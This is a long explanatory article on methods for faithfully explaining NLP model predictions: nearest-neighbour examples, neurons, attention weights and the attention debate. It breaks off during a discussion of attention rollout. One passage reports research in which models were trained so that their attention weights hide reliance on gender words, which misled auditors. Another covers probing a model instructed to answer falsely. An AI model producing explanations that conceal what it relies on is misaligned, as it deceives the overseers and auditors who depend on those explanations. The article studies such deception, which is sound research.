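# Five families of methods for faithfully explaining a model's prediction

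## What a faithful explanation is, and five kinds of evidence for one

To explain a prediction is to give the reasons why a machine learning model produced a particular output for a particular input. The field that studies this is called explainability or interpretability (many researchers who work on language use the two words interchangeably). It exists because a neural network's intermediate results are long lists of unlabeled numbers, whereas anyone can follow a decision tree's branches and read the rule at each fork. Researchers have proposed many methods for finding the reasons behind a neural network's predictions. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its prediction, which is harder to ensure than it may seem.

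*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews over 110 methods that aim to explain models faithfully in natural language processing (NLP). The survey first appeared in 2022, and the journal *Computational Linguistics* published the final version in 2024. It sorts the methods into five families and introduces them with a small example. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a few fixed classes, can label a review positive, negative or neutral. It receives the review "This movie is great. I love it." and correctly answers positive, and someone asks why.

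### What happens inside the classifier

The classifier first splits the review into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones, using stored numbers called *weights*. The vector that encodes a token, or the whole review, at a given layer is called its *representation* at that layer. The layers mix information from different tokens, so a late representation of "it" may carry information about "movie". The last layer produces one score per class and rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one, such as 0.97 for positive, 0.02 for neutral and 0.01 for negative. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

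The weights come from training. Developers supply thousands of reviews with their correct labels, the *training examples*, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the correct labels become more probable. It computes *gradients* to determine which way to adjust them. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one quantity changes by a very small amount. For example, if p is the probability of "positive", x is one of the numbers in the vector for "great", and the gradient ∂p/∂x equals 2, then raising x by 0.001 raises p by about 0.002. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but an explanation method can keep the weights fixed and compute gradients with respect to the input.

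Anyone who has a model's weights can recompute every step of a prediction. But a list of a few million multiplications isn't the kind of explanation people want when they ask why the model made that prediction.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to its readers, whether or not it is faithful.

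Two extreme cases from Lyu and colleagues show that neither quality guarantees the other. In the first, the explanation is a copy of all the model's weights, which is perfectly faithful but tells readers nothing they can use. In the second, someone asks people which words they would use to judge the review, and presents their answer as the classifier's reasons. They will name "great" and "love", and everyone will find the explanation convincing, but it has nothing to do with the classifier because nobody examined the classifier to produce it.

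Real methods can end up close to the second extreme. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then justifies each of the classifier's outputs. Its training rewards it for writing what people write, and nothing ties its text to what the classifier computed. They also describe a case where this does harm, in which a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, worse than a visibly useless one.

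Lending law in the United States turns the same worry into a duty. A creditor who denies someone a loan must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the regulation requires that these "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read this as a demand for faithfulness. Part of the law's purpose is to discourage discrimination, and a creditor who could name an innocuous factor while the model relied on a protected characteristic would defeat it. (In 2025 the federal consumer regulator withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty itself stands.)

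It is as hard to judge the faithfulness of an explanation that looks wrong as of one that looks right. Suppose a method attributes the classifier's positive label for the review to the words "this" and "is". The method may be unfaithful, or the classifier may really rely on those words because of some accident in its training data, in which case the method has uncovered a defect. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

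The definition is loose. Lyu and colleagues find no consistent formal version in the literature and note that authors tend to define faithfulness through whichever test they run. Shanklin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the explanations, which are often ambiguous about the model. If an explanation picks out only the word "great" in a review, one reader may understand that the prediction depends on "great", and another that "great" alone would have been enough for it. If the review also contains "love", the second reading may be true and the first false, since the classifier could still answer "positive" after someone deletes "great". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different working definition, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is easier to measure, but it departs from the older definition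 by admitting explanations that predict well without describing the computation at all.

Whichever definition one prefers, it makes sense to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so it will mislead for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

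### What a model encodes and what it uses

Much research on neural networks studies what information their representations contain. This is easy to confuse with studying why a model made a prediction. The standard tool is a *probe*, a small second classifier that takes the model's representations as input and is trained to predict some property from them, such as the tense of a sentence. If the probe succeeds, the representations encode the property, but the model doesn't necessarily rely on it.

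Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built an experiment in which that conclusion had to be wrong. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only the 69,652 training pairs from a standard data set in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because every example had the same tense, knowing the tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the trained models' representations with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probes did about as well on models trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

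Much of the information had come from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the experimenters started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 percent, which was still above chance and level with the models that had seen mixed tenses. In another, artificial task on strings of letters, a probe could detect a letter that the experimenters had inserted at random. So a network can pick up information that plays no part in its task. A probe might well show, correctly, that the film classifier encodes the present tense of "is" and "love", but this would not explain why the classifier answered "positive".

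These were small networks of a kind now out of date, but the gap has also turned up in newer ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects truth in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They broke the model's representation into 16,384 features and ranked these twice, by how closely they line up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on reversed 6 percent, and removing random ones reversed 1 percent. The study covers one model and one task, and when the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested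 them on the other half, the difference shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 percent. I would not rely on the exact figures, but the order of the groups was the same in every repetition.

Probing can detect information that a model doesn't use, and it can also miss parts of the model that affect its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from experiments on image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some parts of the middle layers, but swapping those parts between images changed the model's answer.

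Lyu and colleagues limit their survey to methods that address why a model made a prediction, which is a question about causes. They cover 110 such methods and exclude work on what a model knows.

### Five answers to the question

*Similarity-based methods* use training examples as evidence. They compare the model's representation of the review with those of the training examples and return the closest, perhaps "The movie is awesome" and "The TV show is great". These examples help explain the prediction only if the model treats inputs with similar representations the same way.

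*Analysis of model-internal structures* examines the network while it processes the review. An analyst might plot the attention weights, which determine how much each token's representation draws on the others, and find that the highest are at "great" and "love". The evidence is the model's internal state, and the analyst has to infer from it that a token with a large weight contributed a lot to the prediction.

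*Backpropagation-based methods* work backwards from the output through the layers to compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to each token's vector, or a variation of it. They treat the tokens with the largest values as the most important. This is evidence of local sensitivity. For example, if "great" became "good" and "love" became "like", the classifier would probably be less confident.

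With *counterfactual intervention*, the evidence is the effect of a change on the model's prediction. For example, we can mask "great" or replace it with "OK", leave the rest of the review as it was, and run the classifier again. If the probability of "positive" drops from 0.97 to 0.60, the word mattered. But some of the drop may occur because "This movie is . I love it." is an unusual input for the classifier.

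*Self-explanatory models* explain their own predictions without an outside method. One might output "positive" along with a sentence saying that "great" and "love" show the writer's approval. Others have a structure whose steps a person can follow. In either case, the explanation may not describe the process that produced the prediction.

"Great" and "love" turn up in nearly all of these answers because the example is an easy one, but the answers need not agree. "Great" could have the largest attention weight in the review even if deleting it lowers the probability only to 0.95, because "love" is still there. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would then explain the prediction differently from someone who only tried the deletion.

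### The survey's comparison

Lyu and colleagues compare the families on five properties.

| Family | Time | Access | Scope | Unit | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based | post-hoc | white-box | local | examples or concepts | importance scores |
| Model-internal structures | post-hoc | white-box | local or global | input features or their interactions | pictures or importance scores |
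| Backpropagation-based | post-hoc | white-box | local | input features or their interactions | pictures or importance scores |
| Counterfactual intervention | post-hoc | black-box or white-box | local or global | input features, examples or concepts | importance scores |
| Self-explanatory models | built-in | white-box | local or global | input features, examples or concepts | importance scores, text or causal graphs |

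*Time* refers to when the explanation arises. A *post-hoc* explanation comes after the prediction, from an external method applied to a model that was not built to give one, while a *built-in* explanation comes from the model itself, along with the prediction. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, call built-in explanations intrinsic, and note that they restrict how developers can build the model and may reduce its accuracy, though not always. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that built-in explanations are more faithful, and would hold them to the same tests as any other.

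Methods differ in the *access* they need. *Black-box* methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* methods also need its internal structure and representations. Only counterfactual intervention has a black-box version in the table, so it is the only post-hoc family that an outsider can use if they can query a model but not inspect it. A black-box method also works on different models, which suits a regulator who has to compare several. The table lists self-explanatory models as white-box, which is a little odd, since a person who asks a chatbot for its reasons sees only text.

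The *scope* column shows whether an explanation is local or global. A *local* explanation covers a single input, or that input and its near neighbours, while a *global* one describes how the model works across the whole range of its data. The question about the film review is local, but asking whether the classifier relies on adjectives in general would be global. Calderon and Reichart observe that a physician with one patient needs a local explanation, while scientists and business managers mostly want global ones. They add that local results can sometimes be averaged into global ones.

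The *unit* is what the explanation describes the prediction in terms of. It can be input features such as tokens, whole training examples, or *concepts*, which can mean anything from phrases to high-level properties of a text. It can also be interactions, such as the effect that "not" and "great" have together but neither has alone. The survey also mentions neurons as units but leaves them out of its table. The *form* is how the explanation is presented. It can be a picture, text, a causal graph, or *importance scores*, which are numbers representing how much each unit contributed. The survey leaves a sixth property, the audience, out of the table because it depends on the task and the particular method.

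Separating unit and form from the rest clarifies the term "saliency method". Many authors use it for backpropagation-based methods, but saliency only means importance scores for input features, which specifies a unit and a form. Lyu and colleagues point out that every family has members that fit this description, though that seems a stretch for similarity-based methods, whose units in the table are examples and concepts. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes such an explanation as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of the i-th token. It then names the techniques that can produce these scores: deleting or replacing tokens, computing gradients, reading off attention weights, or fitting a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single input. Two highlighted copies of the film review could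 therefore look identical but rest on entirely different evidence. The survey's families separate methods by how they compute their scores, although other classifications, including Calderon and Reichart's, group all of these techniques together.

In their survey, Lyu and colleagues do not say which family is the most faithful, because the methods within each family differ too much to be judged together and there is no accepted standard for measuring faithfulness. Instead, they make narrower judgements about which families were motivated by faithfulness from the start and which methods within a family have better evidence. They advise practitioners to choose methods that have both this motivation and empirical support, and to keep the known pitfalls in mind.

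## Explaining a prediction by similar training examples

Similarity-based methods support a model's prediction with similar examples from its training data, much as a doctor can justify a diagnosis by pointing to earlier patients with the same symptoms. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) say that this kind of explanation is transparent and that users accept it. They add that users may not see why the nearest case is relevant, and advise choosing cases for how useful they are as explanations, which is advice about plausibility.

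For the explanation to be faithful, the model must also process similar cases alike. This is plausible for a network's later layers because they receive only the representation from the layer below. Inputs with identical representations therefore get identical outputs, and inputs with nearly identical ones usually get similar outputs. But similar representations don't show how the earlier layers produced them.

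### Finding the nearest examples

Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed the approach for models such as neural networks and decision trees, with medicine in mind. For a neural network, the procedure keeps the trained weights fixed, runs every training example through the model and stores its representation at a chosen layer. It then runs the test case through the same model and returns the k training examples whose representations are closest to that of the test case, called its *k nearest neighbours*.

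Caruana and colleagues use the trained model itself to measure distance between examples. Suppose a classifier labels the review "This movie is great. I love it." positive. The training review "This movie is awful. I hate it." shares five of its seven words, while "A wonderful film" shares none, so counting shared words would pick the negative review as the precedent for a positive label. It would also pick the same review for a good classifier, a bad one and one with random weights, so it could not explain any of them in particular.

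There are several ways to measure distance between representations. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between two vectors. The *dot product* multiplies the vectors' corresponding numbers and adds the results. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths, so it depends only on their directions. Suppose the test case has the representation (3, 4), which has length 5, and there are three training examples.

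| Training example | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 50 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1.41 | 24 |
| (30, 0) | 0.60 | 27.29 | 90 |

The training example most similar to (3, 4) is (6, 8) by cosine similarity, (4, 3) by Euclidean distance, and (30, 0) by dot product. The right measure depends on what the model does next with the vector. If it answers "positive" whenever the second number is larger than the first, it treats (3, 4) and (6, 8) alike and (4, 3) differently, so cosine similarity gives the better example. If it answers "positive" whenever the two numbers add up to less than 10, Euclidean distance does, because (3, 4) and (4, 3) both qualify and (6, 8) does not.

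### Testing the measures

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 similarity measures on two image, two text and two table datasets, using logistic regression and fairly small neural networks. Nine of the measures apply the three formulas above to the raw input, the last hidden layer, or all hidden layers joined together. The other five use the gradient of the *loss*, the error that training reduces, with respect to the model's weights. For example, the gradients of two cases have high cosine similarity if training on either case would move the weights in nearly the same direction.

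The first test checks faithfulness by ranking the training examples by similarity to a test case, once using the trained model and once using a model with random weights. If a measure reflects how the model works, the two rankings should be almost unrelated. Measures on the raw input gave a correlation of exactly 1 because they don't use the model, and measures on all hidden layers reached about 0.8 on handwritten digits. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance on the last hidden layer passed, as did all five gradient measures. The pass mark was generous, though, since the two last-layer measures passed despite correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 on one of the tabular datasets.

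The other two tests concern plausibility. One checks whether the top match belongs to the class the model predicted. In the other, the experimenters randomly merged the original classes into two, trained models on the merged classes, and checked whether the top match came from the same original class as the input. For example, the top match for a cat should be another cat, even if the model was trained with cats and frogs merged into one class.

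| Measure | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence functions | 37.2% | 30.9% |

The dot product did badly because it favours long vectors such as (30, 0) above. A few training examples with unusually long vectors can be the best match for test cases of every class. Influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if a training example were left out, have the same weakness.

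Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, and their analysis suggests why it scores so high on the class test. In logistic regression, the measure is the product of two cosine similarities, one between the inputs and one between the prediction errors, where the error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label. The film review has probabilities (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) for positive, negative and neutral, so its error relative to the predicted label is (−0.03, 0.02, 0.01). A training review labelled positive, with probabilities (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), has the error (−0.10, 0.06, 0.04), and the cosine similarity of the two errors is 0.997. For a training review labelled negative, with probabilities (0.06, 0.90, 0.04), it is −0.74. The measure has a considerable advantage on the class test because it uses the training labels, which the hidden-layer measures don't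 use.

It is also debatable whether a good explanation should always pass that test. If a classifier calls a blurry cat a dog, the nearest examples in its representation space may be a mixture of cats and dogs, and a user would learn something from seeing them. A method that returned only dogs would look more convincing but hide that mixture. The randomization test is limited too, since it only rules out measures that ignore the model. Hanawa and colleagues describe all three tests as minimal requirements.

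### Letting the neighbours vote

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) trained text classifiers in the usual way, then replaced the final step, which turns scores into probabilities, with a vote among the 75 nearest training examples at each layer. Accuracy barely changed. For one network, it fell from 86.7 to 86.6 percent on film reviews and from 81.2 to 81.0 percent on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

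In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the neighbours determine the output, which is the best reply to the objection that similarity isn't a cause. Even *Position* (Dodge, 2022), which argues against explaining predictions by examples, accepts that such explanations are sound for these classifiers. But the neighbours explain the new classifier's prediction and may not explain what the original network would have answered, because two classifiers with almost the same accuracy can still disagree about individual reviews. With a five-layer network, there are also 375 votes, so a user who sees three neighbours has seen less than one percent of them.

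Wallace and colleagues also used the vote to measure how much each word contributed to a prediction, which a list of neighbours doesn't show. They deleted each word in turn and measured how far the share of neighbours supporting the prediction fell. On film reviews averaging 20 words, this method highlighted 3.65 words per review, compared with 5.79 using the network's ordinary probability. They also inserted "terribly" before words of praise in 66 positive examples, as in "terribly impressive". When they ranked the words from most negative to most positive, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.68 using ordinary probabilities and 7.9 using the vote.

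A human reader would agree with the vote about "terribly", but the original network may have treated the word as negative. If so, the less sensible ranking was the faithful one. Lyu and colleagues make a similar objection to the study as a whole, which mostly judges explanations by whether they match human perception. The method also underrates words when the evidence is redundant. If a review praises a film in four different ways, deleting any one of them hardly changes the neighbours, so no word scores as very important.

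*SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) retrieves phrases rather than whole examples. The model stores all the phrases in its training data and returns the five or ten with the highest cosine similarity to the input's representation. For a review that mentions "the good soup", these include "great food" and "excellent taste". During training, the loss also rewards the model for retrieving phrases from which it can predict the correct label. Adding this retrieval layer and another that scores the phrases in the input raised accuracy on film reviews from 94.8 to 95.1 percent for one of the two networks tested.

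They call the retrieved phrases the "most influential", but define influence as cosine similarity. Retrieval affects the weights during training. According to their equations, however, the model computes its final label from the input's own representation, without using the retrieved phrases.

Their main quantitative test trains a separate classifier on only the retrieved phrases that serve as explanations. It did better than a classifier trained on the full reviews, which reached 90 percent. This is good evidence that the phrases indicate the label, but not that the original model used them. Human judges also found the explanations more understandable and trustworthy than those of several other methods. Lyu and colleagues single out one of the human measures as relevant to faithfulness, which is how well people can predict the model's output when given the explanation. The study reports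 how much the explanation improved people's predictions but not the absolute scores, so it is hard to tell how faithful the method is.

### What the neighbours leave out

With an ordinary output layer, the link between a neighbour and the prediction is weaker. Suppose "The movie is awesome" is the nearest training example to our film review. If we removed it and retrained the classifier, the prediction would very probably still be "positive", because thousands of other reviews have the same effect on training. The neighbour illustrates how the model treats such reviews but does not explain why.

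A list of neighbours also doesn't show why they are close. Two reviews may have similar representations because both praise a film, or because both are short and contain the word "movie". Lyu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the family, whose methods present the outcome of the model's reasoning but not the reasoning itself.

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, offer a partial remedy. Their method traces each component of the two texts' representations back to the tokens and scores how much each pair of tokens, one from each text, contributes to the similarity. To test the method, they trained a model to count the nouns that two sentences share, so that they knew which pairs ought to matter. The scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct pairs, compared with 0.67 for scores taken directly from the token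 vectors. They also found that simple token matching can lead similarity models to wrong answers. Their experiments used models built to compare sentences. Applying the method to a classifier's neighbours would mean explaining one explanation with another, this time from the backpropagation family, and someone would have to check the faithfulness of both.

The evidence from users is also mixed. Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which examples gave users more confidence in predictions than lists of contributing features did. Dodge cites later studies in which people liked examples least of four kinds of explanation, or followed incorrect advice because of them. In Dodge's own earlier work on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, fewer than half of the matching people had the label that the explanation was supposed to support in 16 percent of the explanations. However, that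 system matched people by the distance between their input features, which Caruana and colleagues avoided. These findings don't show whether the examples reflect how a model reached its prediction.

### Tracing generated text to training documents

Many ways of tracing a language model's output to training examples require too much computation when the model has learned from trillions of tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead searches the training text for exact matches with the output. It covers all 4.6 trillion training tokens of a model in the OLMo family, whose training data is public.

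OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in the model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It is fast because its index sorts every position in the training text by the text that follows it, so one lookup finds the longest match from any given point in the answer. The tool then keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the prompt and the answer. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

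Liu and colleagues present this as a way to explore where a model may have learned certain word sequences. They use the heuristic that documents with overlapping text are "likely to be influential", but don't claim to have shown influence. They warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the model's answer or as evidence that the answer is true. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition problem, and a step of its calculation, which comes to 210, appears verbatim in the training data. The match doesn't show whether the model memorized the step or worked it out.

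OLMoTrace also doesn't use the model's representations, which were the starting point for Caruana and colleagues. It would return the same documents if a person, rather than the model, had typed the same answer to the same prompt. It would therefore fail a version of the randomization test that kept the text fixed and changed the weights. It can establish that a passage was in the training data, which is useful for checking whether an apparently original phrase is new.

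A failure to find a match is weaker evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests of OLMoTrace on code whose variables and other identifiers had been renamed. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but above 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share, so the tool can miss a passage's source even when little else has changed.

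## Reading the model's internal state: neurons, attention and learned features

The analysis of model-internal structures looks for the explanation of a prediction inside the network, which seems natural because the model computes the prediction there. However, it is hard to get from the network's numbers to a reason for the prediction.

Some of these methods only observe the internal state, while others also change it and check whether the output changes. The difference is important because the experiments with probes showed that a network can encode information it doesn't use.

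### Single neurons

A *neuron* is one position in a layer's list of numbers, and its *activation* is the value at that position for a particular input. In 2015, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei looked for neurons with a recognizable function in a language model that predicted text one character at a time. The model was an LSTM, a network that processes text in order and updates a running summary at each step. They coloured each character of a text according to one neuron's activation. Lyu and colleagues reproduce one of the results, a neuron that switches on inside quotation marks. Other neurons were active inside if-statements in code, or towards the end of a line. Later researchers found LSTM neurons that responded to negation or to intensifying words.

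The quotation neuron is appealing because the model has to track whether a quotation is open in order to close it. But the coloured text shows only that the neuron's activity follows quotations, not that the model uses it to close them. The model could store the same information elsewhere and use that instead. Testing this would require setting the neuron to zero in the middle of a quotation and checking whether the model still closes it. The label "quotation neuron" also depends on which texts the researchers examined, since the same neuron might respond to something unrelated in other texts.

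### Attention as a weighted average

Attention is more convenient to read than thousands of neurons because it supplies one number per token. An attention mechanism computes a score eᵢ for each position i in the text and converts the scores into *attention weights*:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The mechanism then outputs the weighted average Σ αᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the representation at position i.

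*Transformers*, the networks behind most current language models, compute several such averages in parallel at every layer and for every position. Each parallel copy is an *attention head*. The high weights on "great" and "love" that Lyu and colleagues report for the film review are averaged over the heads in the second-to-last of 12 layers. They belong to a special token that stands for the whole text and that the classifier uses to make its prediction.

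Researchers had some reason to read attention weights as word importance. In early translation models, the highest weight was often on the source word being translated. The weights are also part of the computation, since a position with zero weight adds nothing to the average. However, each position contributes αᵢhᵢ, which depends on the vector hᵢ as well as the weight αᵢ. That vector may contain information from the whole sentence, even though a plot of the weights labels it with a single word.

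### The debate over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, followed by one attention mechanism and an output layer.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other importance scores, one based on gradients and one on removing each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation with gradients was about 0.4 on single sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, it rose to about 0.69 and 0.65. They suspected that the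 LSTM caused the disagreement by mixing information from different words before the attention was applied. They acknowledged that the other two scores are not a ground truth, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the attention weights are wrong.

Jain and Wallace also intervened on the attention weights, replacing them and recomputing the output while keeping the LSTM's representations fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference, and for one negative film review the median change in the output was 0.006. They then searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In the same review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the adversarial ones emphasized "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both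 be responsible for the output.

For example, suppose the LSTM has spread the evidence over a three-word text so evenly that the output layer would give the three representations scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. Every weighted average of these scores lies between 2.9 and 3.1, so the probability of "positive" stays between 0.948 and 0.957 whatever the attention weights are. But on hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where the evidence was concentrated in a few words, changing the weights usually did change the output.

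Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, ignoring the component that normally computes them. An average review in one of the data sets has 179 tokens, so many different sets of 179 weights can give the same prediction, which is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

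Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. When they fixed all the weights to be equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. If equal weights work just as well, it's no surprise that adversarial ones do too, so they dropped the two news data sets as test cases. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points and found that the weights for negative diabetes cases varied a lot even without adversarial training.

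They then trained complete adversarial models, using a loss that rewarded each model for matching the original's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original's. This worked on all four remaining data sets. On full-length film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and the divergence between the two models' attention weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Lyu and colleagues write that models trained this way seldom arrived at the adversarial weights. That understates the result, because the weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's but still very different from the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that this should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

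Their best evidence for attention came from a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. They gave it attention weights from different sources and compared the resulting F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
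| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped the simple classifier on every data set, and the adversarial weights did much worse on three of the four. So the learned weights tend to be high for words that are informative about the label. But this is evidence about the task more than about the LSTM, because a word can be useful to the simple classifier even if the LSTM based its prediction on something else.

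*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can train a model to hide what it relies on. The researchers chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty of −λ log(1 − s) to the training loss, where s is the share of attention on those words and λ sets the penalty's strength. In one task, a model had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data the researchers had adjusted to make gender a useful clue. An LSTM model trained normally put 50.3 percent of its attention on gender words and was 96.4 percent accurate. With the penalty, the share fell to 0.08 percent and accuracy stayed the same. A model trained without access to the gender words reached only 93.3 percent accuracy, so the penalized model was evidently still using them.

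The evidence is even clearer in a second task, in which the researchers had labelled biographies as male or female solely by their pronouns. The penalized model put almost no attention on the pronouns but still got every answer right, while a model without the pronouns got 63.3 percent right. The penalty sometimes reduced accuracy. When each input was a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence, and every word of the review was penalized, accuracy fell from 76.9 to 60.6 percent.

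Pruthi and colleagues also investigated how the models used forbidden words while giving them little attention. An LSTM can pass information about a forbidden word to its neighbours, which then receive the attention. When the researchers blocked this route, models tended to make the forbidden word's vector longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2. In a human study, participants who saw the manipulated weights believed that the biased models did not rely on gender.

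Lyu and colleagues present this experiment as a refutation of Wiegreffe and Pinter, although Pruthi and colleagues describe the two papers as parallel work on related questions. The experiment shows that an auditor can't trust attention weights from a company that had a reason to manipulate them, but it doesn't show that an ordinary model's attention weights are misleading.

Most of these experiments concerned text classification, and defenders of attention replied that translation would be a fairer test. Setting a translation model's attention weights all equal makes its translations much worse, whereas random weights barely affect text classifiers. Translation models therefore need attention, but the highest weight doesn't necessarily mark the most important word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites a study of translation in which gradient-based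 scores matched words with their translations better than attention did.

Bastings and Filippova question why a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most would use attention. Gradients and word removal address that question directly and take into account the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe only one point along the way. Gradients also take little computation and only one line of code in common software. Researchers had even been judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, when they could have used the gradients themselves.

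This is a good argument against attention as a first choice, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are faithful. Bastings and Filippova mention that some of them are unreliable too, and that a list of word scores explains very little about a deep network. They still think it is worth studying what attention does in a model, and accept that attention may be a useful explanation for other purposes. In one study, for example, attention trained on human annotations helped people complete a task faster.

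### Three causes of failure

Lyu and colleagues give three possible reasons why attention weights can be unfaithful, one of which is that the representations are already mixtures when attention is applied. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) accept that the weights explain how much each intermediate representation matters to the average. But they consider it a mistake to assign that importance to the word at the same position, because the LSTM may have mixed or moved the information.

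Developers can reduce this mixing during training. Tutek and Šnajder, for instance, penalized the distance between each intermediate representation and its input word, or trained the model to recover the word from the representation. Changing the attention weights then affected the predictions more. But the weights explain the retrained model and may not explain the original one. Wallace and colleagues' vote among neighbours has the same limitation.

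Another cause is that analysts often plot the weights from only one layer, and often for only one token, even though information passes through every layer on its way to the output. The last cause is that the design of attention does not ensure that a high weight has a large effect on the prediction. Several researchers have therefore combined attention with gradients.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

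Abnar and Zuidema (2020) addressed the locality problem with *attention rollout*, which tracks the attention weights through all the layers. Suppose a transformer has two layers and its input has two tokens. Each row below contains the weights used to combine the two tokens' old representations into one token's new representation.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.1) |
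| Second token | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9) |

In layer 1, the first token's representation comes mostly from the second token. Someone who looked only at layer 2 would miss this and conclude that 90 percent of the first token's final representation comes from the first token itself.

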